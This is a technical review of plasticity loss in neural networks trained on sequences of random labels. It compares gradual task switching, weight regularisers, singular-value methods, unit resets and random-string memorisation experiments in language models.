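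Changing the images along with the labels would not remove the benefit, since features learned on one set of photographs also help with another. Swapping layers between the older network and a fresh one would be more informative. An experimenter could build one network from the older network's early layers and fresh later layers, and another from fresh early layers and the older network's later layers, then scale the weights back to their original size and train both on a new labelling. If the first learned faster than an entirely fresh network and the second more slowly, that would suggest the flat curve came from the early layers' benefit offsetting the later layers' harm.

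## Does the sudden change of labels cause the loss?

A sudden change of labels makes plasticity loss much worse, but networks can also lose plasticity without one. The usual test replaces every label at once. The random-label tests in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, from May 2026, still use a completely new labelling for each task. Liu and Mou object that few real changes happen this way. For example, the word "sick" has come to mean "cool" as well as "ill", but English speakers use both senses, and the change didn't happen all at once. Liu and Mou accept that some changes are abrupt, as when a robot moves to a new environment. But if networks lost plasticity only after abrupt and total change, we would learn little from the random-label test about how they adapt to slower changes.

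### Redrawing a few labels at a time

Lyle and colleagues (2024) tested this by varying how many labels changed at once. They trained convolutional networks to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images and redrew between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time. Smaller redraws came more often, so the total relabelling for every network was equal to 40 complete redraws.

| Labels redrawn at once | Updates between redraws | Redraws in the run |
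|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 400 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 40 |

Redrawing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm. Redrawing 10% made the decline considerably faster, and larger fractions made it faster still. The pattern was similar with ReLU, GELU and leaky ReLU, though leaky ReLU networks declined a little more smoothly.

The network that had 1% of its labels redrawn at a time must have kept learning to do well over 4,000 redraws. If it had stopped, it would still have had 99% of its labels right after one redraw, but only about 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500.

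However, the smaller redraws also came closer together, which matters for Adam. With the usual settings, 1,000 updates with near-zero gradients reduce the denominator in Adam's update to about 61% of its earlier value, while 10,000 reduce it to less than 1%. The denominator would therefore still be large enough to limit the step size when the next 1% redraw came, but not when the next 10% redraw came. Part of the difference between the 1% and 10% redraws may come from this longer wait. Redrawing 1% of the labels every 10,000 updates would help separate the effect of the redraw's size from that of the wait, although fewer labels would then be redrawn in total.

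### Fading one labelling into the next

Liu and Mou let all the labels change together but spread each change over many small steps. In their method, called output interpolation, the target for each image is a set of probabilities that moves from the old label to the new one through a uniform distribution:

target = (1 − 2α) × old + 2α × u, for α from 0 to ½

target = (2α − 1) × new + (2 − 2α) × u, for α from ½ to 1

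The targets "old" and "new" each give one label a probability of 1, u gives every label the same probability, and α rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps. With ten labels, an image whose label changes has the following targets:

| α | Old label | New label | Each other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

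After an abrupt switch, a network also tends to erase its old answers before it learns new ones. Interpolation produces a similar process at a controlled pace. With a step size of 0.02, each transition takes 50 steps, and the target for the old label falls by 0.036 at a time instead of by 1.

Liu and Mou compared step sizes of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on Random MNIST, their sequence of random labellings of 5,120 digits. With a step size of 1, which is an abrupt switch, accuracy dropped markedly after about 20 tasks. A step size of 0.5 only reduced the drop, while 0.02 kept accuracy nearly perfect throughout. Their main comparison also used a step size of 0.02, or 50 steps per transition. There, a minor loss of plasticity appeared after about task 35, but the network still did far better than under abrupt switching.

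These results support the claim that the severity of plasticity loss depends on how abruptly the task changes. Measurements inside the network also fit this claim. When the task changed in smaller steps, fewer units were dormant (defined by Liu and Mou as active for at most 1% of inputs). The loss also curved less sharply in its steepest direction, and the hidden layers changed more between tasks, a sign that they could still adapt.

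### Gradual change or softer targets?

Interpolation makes the relabelling gradual, but it also discourages the network from becoming overconfident. If Liu and Mou divided training evenly among the 50 steps, the largest target probability was above 0.9 only about 11% of the time, whereas with ordinary labels it is always 1. Confident wrong answers produce large gradients when the labels switch, so softer targets might help even if the labels still changed abruptly.

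Lyle and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this in a simple game based on image classification. The network's predictions had become so certain that its loss jumped when a new task began. Label smoothing, which mixes a fixed share of the uniform distribution into every target, reduced the problem. With ten labels and a share of 10%, the correct label has a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. If a network matched these targets and an image's label then changed, its loss on the new label would be about 4.6, compared with 9.1 for the 99.9% confident network in the earlier example.

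Liu and Mou compared interpolation with four remedies under abrupt switching: penalising large weights, penalising the singular values of the weight matrices, shrinking the weights while adding noise, and resetting dormant units. They did not include plain label smoothing, so the MNIST result cannot separate the benefit of gradual change from that of softer targets. With a step size of 0.5, interpolation has only two steps, and the old label's target falls from 1 to 0.1 at once. This is nearly as abrupt as an ordinary switch, yet the decline was milder, so training the network to give uniform answers between tasks may help in its own right.

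Training time is a smaller concern. Liu and Mou report 240 epochs per task for every method, but not how they divided these among the steps. If the 240 epochs covered a whole transition, the new label was the most probable target for only about half of them, so the interpolated network did better despite less training on the new labels. If each step had its own 240 epochs, the network had 50 times as much training as the others, but this reading is less natural. Tuning is also unlikely to explain the advantage, since Liu and Mou tuned each competing remedy separately for each benchmark but used 50 steps for all of them.

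Task sampling, their other method, changes tasks gradually without using soft targets. For a dataset of M examples, it combines about (1 − α)M examples from the old task with αM from the new one, each with a definite answer, and raises α in steps. This preserved plasticity in text tasks. It also worked on a sequence of tasks that rearranged the pixels of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. An untreated network lost about 10% in test accuracy there over 100 tasks, and task sampling was one of the two best methods at the end.

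The same method would be harder to interpret with random image labels. If an experimenter drew the two subsets independently, about a quarter of the images would appear in both at α = 0.5, usually with conflicting labels. The best prediction for those images would split the probability between the two labels, so the targets would in effect be soft again. Partial relabelling is a cleaner control because each image has only one label at any time. It is the best evidence that gradual change itself protects networks that memorise random labels, though the uncertainty about Adam remains.

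### The theorem about small changes

Liu and Mou also offer a theorem to explain why gradual change should help. It treats the loss as a landscape over the network's weights, with the trained network near the bottom of a basin. If the basin moves only slightly, the network is still inside it and can follow it to its new lowest point. After a large move, the network may get stuck in a worse basin. The argument has four steps:

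1. Around its minimum θ*, the loss f is strongly convex out to a distance r, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate reaches the minimum from anywhere in this region.
2. After a small change of task, the new loss is g(θ) = f(Wθ), where W is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the weights only slightly. The new landscape is a transformed copy of the old one, with an equally low minimum at W⁻¹θ*.
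3. The minimum moves by at most ε‖θ*‖, where ε limits the stretching and ‖θ*‖ is the overall size of the weights. If this distance is small enough, the old weights lie inside the new basin.
4. Gradient descent reaches the new minimum, and the argument starts again with the next small change.

The largest change the theorem allows is

ε = (r − c) / (r − c + ‖θ*‖),

where c is roughly how far the network may still be from the old minimum. For example, with r = 1, c = 0.5 and ‖θ*‖ = 50, ε is about 1%. Networks with larger weights therefore tolerate smaller changes. The region that the proof guarantees also shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε at each step. At 1% per step, its radius falls to about 60% of the original after 50 steps and below 1% after 500, which is only ten tasks of 50 steps each. To keep the guarantee over a long sequence, the changes would have to become smaller and smaller.

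### Do redrawn labels meet its conditions?

Class-shuffled tasks fit the form f(Wθ) exactly, with W permuting the output layer's weights, but they also show a gap in the proof. A permutation does not stretch the weights, so it satisfies the theorem's limit on W for any ε, even though the labels have changed abruptly and the minimum may have moved far. The third step holds only under a stronger condition, such as W being close to the identity matrix, which leaves every weight unchanged.

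With random labels, there is no reason to expect a suitable W. The same matrix would have to work for every setting of the weights, but the labels of different images change in unrelated ways. A network large enough to memorise any labelling has an equally good solution after a redraw, but that solution need not be nearby. In the standard 1,200-image format, a complete redraw almost always requires new features as well as new output weights. A nearby solution is more plausible if only 1% of the labels change, but the network must still be able to correct its answers for those images without disturbing the others. This ability declines as plasticity is lost, so the theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain.

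The loss with interpolated targets doesn't fit the form f(Wθ) either. f(Wθ) has the same minimum value as f, but the lowest possible cross-entropy rises from zero for definite labels to 2.3 for uniform targets over ten labels. Subtracting the lowest possible loss at each step would remove this mismatch without changing the gradients, but we would still need to find a W.

Strong convexity fails more clearly. Once a network has every definite label right, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its output weights, so the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. Softened targets avoid this problem because their best output is finite. But the MNIST network in these experiments uses layer normalisation, so scaling up a hidden layer's weights and biases leaves the loss essentially unchanged, and a strongly convex basin cannot have such a flat direction.

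Liu and Mou acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for all real tasks, but note that these assumptions are standard in optimisation theory and that local strong convexity arises near well-behaved minima. The theorem also applies to plain gradient descent that converges after each change, while the experiments used Adam for a limited number of epochs. The theorem illustrates why small changes might be safer, but the evidence for gradual change comes from the experiments.

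### Plasticity loss under slow change, and without any change

Abrupt relabelling does not always cause a decline. Liu and Mou's own ResNet-18 kept nearly perfect accuracy under abrupt switching when they penalised large weights. Dohare and colleagues also found a decline under slow change, using a small artificial task called Slowly-Changing Regression. Each input has 21 variable bits. Six are random for every example, while the other 15 stay the same for 10,000 examples at a time, after which one of them flips. A network with five hidden units has to predict numerical targets produced by a fixed network with 100 hidden units.

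Over 3 million examples, or about 300 flips, the small network's error first fell and then rose. This happened with all six activation functions and every learning rate tested. With ReLU and tanh, the error eventually reached that of a linear model, while performance declined less with ELU.

Dohare and colleagues describe the change in this task as slow and continual, but each flip is a small, sudden change. Between flips, only the six random bits vary, so there are 64 possible inputs. A flip replaces all 64 at once, although each new input differs from an old one by a single bit. Mixing old and new inputs, as in task sampling, might have reduced the loss. Unlike a large network memorising labels, the small network also cannot represent the target function exactly, so it has to keep adjusting its approximation.

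Making abrupt changes rarer did not prevent the decline. On Permuted MNIST, Dohare and colleagues varied the length of each task from 10,000 to a million examples and trained on 48 million in total. Accuracy fell across tasks even with the longest tasks. They used SGD, so Adam's oversized steps cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

Damage can also build up before the targets change. Lyle and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks on fixed random numerical targets, to which they added a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32. They then gave every network new random targets. Networks first trained with a larger constant ended with higher error on the second task, even when the new targets were centred on zero. All the networks went through one abrupt switch, so abruptness cannot explain the differences between them. The networks had reproduced the constant mainly through their hidden features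 instead of their output biases, and one direction in the features had become much larger than the rest. Layer normalisation reduced the harm but did not remove it. The sharpening of the loss landscape that Lyle and colleagues (2023) observed also builds up gradually during training.

In warm-starting, a network trains on part of a dataset and then on all of it, and no label changes. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) counts the resulting drop in performance on unseen data as plasticity loss. Dohare and colleagues cite work in which each extra stage of such pretraining made the final result worse, though the effect was small and was on generalisation rather than trainability.

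## Which changes to training preserve the ability to memorise?

Some changes to training can let a network memorise dozens or even hundreds of random labellings in a row. Layer normalisation combined with a mild penalty on large weights has worked in several architectures, but it failed in at least one study. Most other remedies also do well in some experiments and badly in others. Each remedy mainly targets one of the faults described earlier, such as growing weights, uneven weight matrices or units that stop responding.

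### Pulling the weights back

L2 regularisation adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ is the list of all weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. Its gradient pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to the weight's size, which counters the growth of weights over a sequence of tasks. Kumar and colleagues found that, in their small networks, L2 regularisation completely prevented plasticity loss on Permuted MNIST, but plasticity loss remained large when the networks memorised random labels for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

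They give two possible reasons. Pulling all the weights towards zero can lower the rank of the weight matrices, so that each layer passes on fewer independent patterns. It can also leave a unit with tiny input and output weights. Such a unit learns very slowly, because the gradient for each set of weights depends on the size of the other set.

Their own method, L2 Init, pulls the weights towards their initial values θ₀ instead of zero:

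loss = training loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

A weight that the current task does not need drifts back to where it started, so the network always has some weights in the same state as a fresh network's. This amounts to resetting individual weights gradually, without having to decide which ones to reset or when. With plain SGD and learning rate α, each update becomes

new θ = (1 − 2αλ) θ + 2αλ θ₀ − α × gradient of the training loss.

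For SGD on random MNIST labels, the best settings were a step size of α = 0.01 and a penalty strength of λ = 0.01. With these settings, a weight that gets no gradient from the task, such as one feeding a dead unit, moves 0.02% of the remaining distance back to its initial value at each update. Over a task of 30,000 updates, it covers 99.8% of the original distance. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the task's gradient, so the speed of recovery depends less on λ.

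Networks trained with L2 Init kept their plasticity on both random-label sequences. L2 Init ranked among the top three of eight methods on each of the study's five task sequences, measured by accuracy averaged over the whole run.

Keeping the target fixed was important. Drawing new random target values from the initial distribution at every update caused the network to lose its plasticity on random MNIST labels. The initial values average to zero, so targets that keep changing pull each weight towards zero on average. This variant is therefore ordinary L2 with added noise, and it failed on the same kind of task as L2. Replacing the squared distance with the absolute distance made no difference on random labels.

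Shrink and Perturb multiplies all the weights by a factor p just below 1 and adds a little random noise:

new θ = pθ + σε,

where ε comes from the same distribution as the initial weights. Shrinking keeps the weights small, and the noise restores some of the variety of a fresh network. The best settings for random labels were p = 0.9999 and σ = 0.01. If this step follows every update, a weight that the task does not use loses most of its old value over about 10,000 updates and settles into random values with about 71% of the spread of fresh weights. But the noise also disturbs the weights that the task does use. This may be why Shrink and Perturb reduced plasticity loss in these experiments but gave lower accuracy than L2 Init.

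### Keeping weight matrices even

Shrinking every weight by the same factor does not make a matrix's singular values more even, because the ratio between the largest and smallest stays the same. The table shows how idealised versions of several remedies would change a matrix with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01. In real training, the task's gradient would oppose these changes.

| Remedy | Effect on the matrix | Singular values afterwards | Condition number |
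|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 10, 1, 0.01 | 1,000 |
| L2 | Halves all the weights, for example | 5, 0.5, 0.005 | 1,000 |
| Normalise-and-project | Restores the original overall size, here √3 | 1.72, 0.17, 0.0017 | 1,000 |
| Spectral regularisation | Moves the largest value to 1 | 1, 1, 0.01 | 100 |
| SingularClip, c = 2 | Clips values to between ½ and 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 |
| Isometry penalty | Moves every value to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

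Normalise-and-project combines layer normalisation with regular rescaling of each weight matrix. Spectral regularisation penalises only the largest singular value, so the smallest can keep falling.

Kastner and colleagues designed SingularClip to limit both the largest and smallest singular values of each weight matrix. At regular intervals, it splits each matrix into its singular values and directions, moves any value outside the range from 1/c to c to the nearest limit, and reassembles the matrix. The result is the closest matrix to the original with singular values in this range, measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries, so the network should keep much of what it has learned.

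With c = 2 and one clipping per task, SingularClip had the highest average online accuracy on random labels for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It lost little plasticity over 100 tasks, while alternatives including normalise-and-project, spectral regularisation, and Shrink and Perturb either declined or stopped improving early. It added little computation, since decomposing a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix took about 51 milliseconds. But clipping once per task requires knowing the task length, which L2 Init does not need.

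A further experiment complicates their explanation. Limiting only the large singular values gave strong gains on a selection of image tasks, while raising only the small ones did about as well as no treatment. Doing both worked best. Small singular values may slow learning, but raising them helps little unless something also stops the weights from growing.

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* goes further and pushes every singular value towards 1. A layer is isometric if it preserves the length of any signal that passes through it, so gradients in some directions don't fade while others grow. The penalty for a weight matrix W with singular values σᵢ is

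‖WᵀW − I‖² = Σ (σᵢ² − 1)²,

where I is the identity matrix. (If W has more columns than rows, WWᵀ replaces WᵀW.) An optimiser called AdamO applies this penalty separately from the task's gradient, so that the penalty does not distort Adam's running averages.

The penalty may also revive dead units. A dead ReLU unit gets no gradient from the task, but the penalty still acts on its weights, because it pushes the weight vectors of different units towards right angles with each other. As the live units learn, their weight vectors turn, and the penalty turns the dead unit's vector in response. This can make the unit's preactivation positive again for some images. Revival is not guaranteed, but AdamO left fewer dormant units than the baseline methods.

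In the random-label test, four-layer MLPs memorised CIFAR-10 labels for 200 tasks of 256 epochs each. AdamO outperformed L2 Init, spectral regularisation, normalise-and-project and a method that resets dormant units. AdamO worked over a fairly broad range of penalty strengths, but a penalty that was too strong interfered with learning the task.

### Replacing units or changing their activation function

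Other methods find the units that contribute least and give them new weights. ReDo measures each unit's average activity on a batch of data and resets units that are much less active than the rest of their layer. Continual backpropagation keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, based on its activity and the size of its output weights, and steadily replaces a small fraction of the lowest-scoring units. New units are exempt from replacement for their first 100 updates, since they have not yet had time to become useful.

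In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, ReDo and continual backpropagation replaced units at very different rates under their best settings. On random MNIST labels, ReDo checked for dormant units only once per task. Continual backpropagation had a replacement rate of 0.001 per update, which in a layer of 100 units comes to nearly 3,000 replacements per task, probably repeatedly in the same few positions. Both methods still performed about as well as L2 Init over the five task sequences. Networks trained with continual backpropagation also had surprisingly large weights, so a network can keep its plasticity without small weights.

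Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that resetting dead or redundant units made networks more robust than ordinary training did, but sometimes slowed learning within a task. Random labels may make this slowdown worse. A unit that responds to only 12 of 1,200 images could be reset because its average activity is low, even though the network may need it to tell those 12 apart.

Changing the activation function can prevent units from dying. Leaky ReLU with a steep enough slope did this in the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier. Concatenated ReLU gives each unit two outputs, one for positive sums and one for negative sums, so one of them is active whenever the sum is not zero. This doubles the number of inputs to the next layer, so Kumar and colleagues used fewer units to keep the number of parameters about the same. These networks lost some plasticity on random labels, but their overall accuracy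 stayed high.

In a related approach, Razavi Rohani and colleagues mix a linear component into a unit's activation function when little gradient passes through it. Nakatsuka and Kubo, as described earlier, protect units without changing the activation function, by centring the hidden layers and restraining the biases.

### Layer normalisation with L2

Layer normalisation limits how far the preactivations can drift but doesn't stop the weights from growing, so Lyle and colleagues (2024) combined it with L2 regularisation, which limits that growth. On its own, layer normalisation prevented only some of the plasticity loss in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

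The team tested the combination on an MLP, a convolutional network and ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 images and a penalty strength of 0.00001. Each network trained on 20 tasks, with 75,000 updates per task. Accuracy tended to rise from task to task, which they took as a sign that the networks were learning something useful about the tasks in general.

Part of the rise may have a simpler explanation. In some versions of the task, only half of the data changed at a switch. In one version it was always the same half, so the network could keep its answers for the other half and improve on them. Another version began with images from a single class and added a class at each switch. The rise therefore doesn't only reflect memorising new random labels.

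In a longer experiment with random labels throughout, MLPs with layer normalisation and the same L2 penalty memorised 200 labellings in turn, with 200,000 updates for each, and still finished with close to 100% accuracy. This is among the strongest results for any remedy, though final accuracy after so many updates would not reveal a moderate slowdown in learning. The same study found that plasticity loss often appeared as a shallower learning curve rather than worse final performance.

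Dividing the preactivations by their standard deviation usually contributed more to the benefit of normalisation than subtracting their mean. Normalisation often still helped when the ReLU's switching point was shifted by 1 in either direction from the centre of the preactivations. Keeping the preactivations in a stable range therefore seems to matter more than exactly where that range lies. The MLP was an exception, as it struggled without mean subtraction across each batch. Centring the input images gave it most of the same benefit, which fits the evidence that inputs with no negative values make ReLU units more likely to die.

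The team tried adding more elaborate remedies to layer normalisation: penalising large gradients, holding some of the network's features near their initial values, and using Shampoo, an optimiser that takes curvature into account. Some of these improved the final results on some tasks, but none consistently beat layer normalisation with L2.

### Starting again at every switch

The simplest remedy is to give the network new random weights each time the task changes. A reset network should do equally well on every task, so its score is the baseline that other remedies have to beat. Kastner and colleagues found that reset networks lost very little plasticity, and they attribute any loss to causes outside the weights, such as out-of-date averages in the optimiser.

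However, resetting did worst on random labels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the tasks were too short for a fresh network to memorise the labels. On CIFAR-10, the network made ten passes through 2,048 images in batches of 512, which is only 40 updates, compared with 30,000 in the format of Kumar and colleagues. The ImageNet tasks were harder still, because the network had 80 updates to memorise about 163,000 bits of labels, or roughly 2,000 bits per update.

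After every reset, the network repeats only the first 40 updates of its training. If a fresh network averages 30% accuracy over those updates, the reset network will average about 30% on every task. Its accuracy stays flat across tasks and it has no plasticity loss by either of the usual measures, but it learns very little.

A network that keeps its weights between tasks can reuse its features to learn later tasks faster. In Yu and Guth's experiments, each epoch spent on one labelling saved about one epoch on the next. If this held for tasks of only ten epochs, a network that needs 30 epochs to memorise a labelling from scratch could do so by its third task, whereas a network that is regularly reset never would. The saving disappeared when the labels changed every epoch, so it may well be smaller with ten-epoch tasks.

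SingularClip both prevents damage and lets the network build up useful features, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to its advantage on these tasks. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Liu and Mou, who used longer tasks, tested full resetting, so it is unclear whether their best remedies on random labels did better than starting again.

### Protection can slow learning

A remedy can prevent a decline over many tasks and still make each task slower to learn. Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that convolutional networks with layer normalisation and an L2 penalty reached slightly lower peak accuracy than those with layer normalisation alone. Making the penalty ten times weaker and the tasks longer closed much of the gap. Learning also slowed when they rescaled each layer's weights to their initial size.

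The slowdown and the protection partly have the same cause. To give random labels high probabilities, a network without normalisation in its last layer usually needs large output weights, and the penalty keeps shrinking those weights. The network therefore needs more updates to fit the labels and ends up less confident. Lower confidence also makes the next switch less abrupt, as it does with label smoothing.

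Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the number of tasks. Suppose an untreated network averages 95% on its first task and loses 1.5 points with each new one, while a treated network averages 70% on every task. The untreated network does better on each of the first 17 tasks, and its average over 30 tasks is still higher, at about 73%. Over 50 tasks, its average is about 58%, well below the treated network's 70%.

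Run length can therefore change both how remedies rank and which settings researchers choose when they tune for average performance over the whole run.

### Why studies rank the remedies differently

The table lists the main random-label results that appear to conflict. In the text task, Liu and Mou trained one block of T5-small, a pre-trained transformer, to turn random strings into other random strings.

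| Remedy | Favourable results | Less favourable results |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Liu and Mou: ResNet-18 stayed nearly perfect. Lyle and colleagues (2024): MLP with layer normalisation close to 100% after 200 labellings | Kumar and colleagues: large loss remained. Liu and Mou: MLP with layer normalisation fell as fast as without L2 |
| L2 Init | Kumar and colleagues: kept its plasticity | *Dynamical Isometry*: behind AdamO |
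| Shrink and Perturb | Liu and Mou: did well on text | Liu and Mou: erratic on images. Kastner and colleagues: behind SingularClip |
| Spectral regularisation | Liu and Mou: did well on text | Liu and Mou: erratic on images. Kastner and colleagues: behind SingularClip |
| ReDo | Kumar and colleagues: similar to L2 Init | Liu and Mou: moderate help on images, less on text |

The results conflict most over L2. Liu and Mou suggest that it failed to preserve their MLP's ability to memorise because of dormant units and the lack of skip connections. Another possible explanation is the type of normalisation. Their ResNet-18 used batch normalisation, which centres each unit's preactivations across the images in a batch, so a unit cannot easily become negative for all of them. The main remaining problem would then be growing weights, which L2 counteracts. The MLP used layer normalisation, which centres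 preactivations across the whole layer for each image, so a single unit can still become negative for every image, and L2 does not correct this.

But an MLP with both layer normalisation and L2 regularisation kept its plasticity in the experiments by Lyle and colleagues (2024), so the architecture can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also trained their MLPs very differently.

| | Lyle and colleagues (2024) | Liu and Mou |
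|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 | 5,120 MNIST digits |
| Units per hidden layer | 512 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Updates per task | 200,000 | 2,400 |
| Learning rate × updates | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Result | Close to 100% after 200 labellings | Near chance after 50 labellings |

With Adam, the learning rate times the number of updates roughly limits how far a weight can move during a task. The two studies' limits are almost equal, so step size may be the important difference. Units can die within a few updates after a switch, when Adam's steps may be several times the learning rate. Ten steps of five times the learning rate would move a weight by 0.05 in the second study, but only by 0.0005 in the first. Under PyTorch's default settings, fresh weights in a layer with 256 inputs are no larger than about 0.06, so a move of 0.05 could easily push a unit's preactivation below zero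 for every image. With much smaller steps, the gradients for different images have time to diverge before the unit dies.

A poorly chosen penalty strength is a less likely explanation, since Liu and Mou tried values from 0.1 down to 0.0000001. They also tried learning rates as low as 0.0001, but a network trained at a low rate may not have time to memorise the labels in the 2,400 updates each task allows. Short tasks can therefore require a learning rate at which L2 no longer protects the network.

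For Shrink and Perturb, Liu and Mou point to earlier evidence that transformers tolerate disturbances better than convolutional networks. Depth could also explain the difference, because noise in the weights can build up through many layers in ResNet-18 but only one block in their transformer. The studies also shrank the weights by different amounts. The mildest factor Liu and Mou tried was 0.9, which removes 10% of every weight at once, whereas Kumar and colleagues got their best random-label results with 0.9999. One large change seems more likely to produce erratic results than many tiny ones.

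According to research cited by Liu and Mou, ReDo works poorly with transformers because smooth activation functions and centring by layer normalisation leave few dead units to reset. This explanation may not apply to their own model, because the standard T5-small uses ReLU and its normalisation layers rescale without centring.

The result for L2 Init may depend on tuning. Kumar and colleagues found that the method was sensitive to the strength of its penalty and that 0.01 worked best across their tasks. The comparison in *Dynamical Isometry* used 0.001, but its networks were larger and their weights were initialised differently. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap with AdamO. L2 Init, SingularClip, AdamO and gradual switching each ranked at or near the top in the study that introduced them, so comparisons by researchers with no method of their own would be more convincing.

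The ranking of remedies also depends on what is already in the network. According to *Dynamical Isometry*, earlier work on normalise-and-project found that adding it to ReDo, L2 Init or Shrink and Perturb made the differences between them negligible. These remedies may partly correct the same fault, in which case the choice between them matters little in a network that already has normalisation and controlled weights. The untreated networks in Kumar and colleagues' study had no normalisation layers, while those in Kastner and colleagues' study did, so a remedy that helped a great deal in the first study could have had much less to correct in the second.

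## Do language models get slower or faster at memorising new random strings?

The two main experiments on this question had opposite results. Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, memorised a random string nearly four times as fast after learning 15 others, while a transformer cut down to a single block got worse at memorising random text. Both results may well hold, because Pythia-1B received at most 1,600 weight updates in the whole run, while the cut-down transformer received 72,000 on every task.

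### Training a language model on a random string

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. An experimenter makes it memorise a string by training it to predict every token from the ones before it, using the cross-entropy averaged over all positions as the loss. With a single string, an epoch (one pass through the data) is one weight update, compared with 75 in the image experiments of Kumar and colleagues.

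Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, used this method with strings of up to 1,024 letters, each letter being one token. They scored a model by its next-token accuracy:

accuracy = (positions where the model's most probable token is correct) / (length of the string).

The model receives the true preceding letters at every position, so a wrong prediction does not cause errors later in the string.

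A letter drawn evenly from 26 carries log₂(26), or about 4.70 bits. A full string therefore contains

1,024 × log₂(26) ≈ 4,813 bits,

slightly more than the 3,986 bits in a 1,200-image labelling. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with a billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits. One string would fill little more than a millionth of that, so a model that learns it slowly is not short of room.

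In the image test, the network has to match each label to a picture. In a string, it has to use the preceding letters to identify each position. Three letters are usually enough, because they can form 17,576 combinations, so about 94% of the positions in a 1,024-letter string follow a triple that occurs nowhere else in it. A new string therefore changes both the inputs and the answers, whereas a new labelling keeps the same images.

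### Guessing comes before memorising

Speicher and colleagues trained models from the Pythia (70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters), Phi (1.3 and 2.7 billion) and Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion) families. They trained the pretrained models on each string for 100 epochs and allowed most untrained models 300. Every result is an average over five random strings.

Accuracy rose in two stages. In the guessing phase, it climbed quickly to the level of random guessing among the letters in use and stayed there. For Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B, this took about eight epochs. In the memorisation phase, it rose more slowly towards 100%.

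The models' probabilities explain the plateau. During the guessing phase, a model moved all its probability onto the letters in the string's alphabet and spread it evenly among them, because it had learned which letters occur but not where. The spread then narrowed as the model learned the letter at each position, in an order almost unrelated to the letters' place in the string.

Learning the alphabet can lower the loss more than memorising the string does. A model that assigned equal probability to 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits per position, and restricting its predictions to 26 equally likely letters would cut this to 4.7. Over 1,024 positions, this would reduce the total loss by about 11,000 bits, more than twice the information in the string, before the model had memorised any of it.

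Llama 2 had no guessing phase. Before any training on the string, it put almost all its probability on the right alphabet after reading about 100 letters. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its current input without any change to its weights. But when the alphabet was made of tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary, Llama2-13B went through a guessing phase too.

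### Strings with less information took longer

In the image test, fewer possible labels mean fewer bits to memorise and an easier task, but the models took longer to memorise strings with fewer different letters. They memorised strings built from 13 or 26 different letters first, and strings built from two or four last. Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B did not finish memorising the two- and four-letter strings within 100 epochs.

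Speicher and colleagues tested whether alphabet size or entropy (the average information per letter) was responsible. They kept all 26 letters but made "a" more common, until the entropy matched that of the smaller alphabets. The curves looked very similar to the earlier ones, so entropy was responsible.

They suggest that a few preceding letters are more informative about the next letter in a high-entropy string than in a low-entropy one. The last column of the table gives the number of preceding letters that uniquely identify about 94% or more of the positions.

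| Letters in the alphabet | Bits in 1,024 letters | Accuracy of guessing | Context needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 50% | 14 letters |
| 4 | 2,048 | 25% | 7 letters |
| 7 | 2,875 | 14% | 5 letters |
| 13 | 3,789 | 8% | 4 letters |
| 26 | 4,813 | 4% | 3 letters |

When a string uses only two letters, the model has to combine 14 earlier tokens to identify its position in the string. But this cannot be the full explanation. In another experiment, the team made some letters more likely to follow others, which made each preceding letter more informative. The models predicted letters more accurately, but they did not finish memorising any sooner.

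Longer strings took longer to memorise when every letter was drawn independently. Cutting a string into as many as 64 pieces and training on them together made hardly any difference, so the total number of independent letters seems to matter more than how they are arranged. Larger models in the same family tended to memorise faster, and pretrained models memorised faster than untrained ones. Mixing the random strings with ordinary text slowed memorisation, but it still went through the same two phases.

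The two-letter strings show that the number of bits alone does not determine how hard a string is to memorise. In a plasticity test, every string in the sequence should therefore have the same length, alphabet and letter frequencies.

### What a plasticity score has to leave out

A model that has memorised one string of lowercase letters has already learned the alphabet of the next. This can make it appear to memorise faster than a new model when it doesn't. Suppose both models need 20 epochs to go from randomly guessing lowercase letters to full accuracy, but the new model first needs eight epochs to learn the alphabet. The new model would take 28 epochs in total and the other would take 20. An experimenter who wants to measure memorisation should therefore count epochs from the point where accuracy reaches the guessing level.

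Raw accuracy also needs correcting. With an alphabet of ℓ letters, the share of the possible improvement over guessing is

(accuracy − 1/ℓ) / (1 − 1/ℓ).

An accuracy of 60% becomes 20% for a two-letter string and 58% for a 26-letter one.

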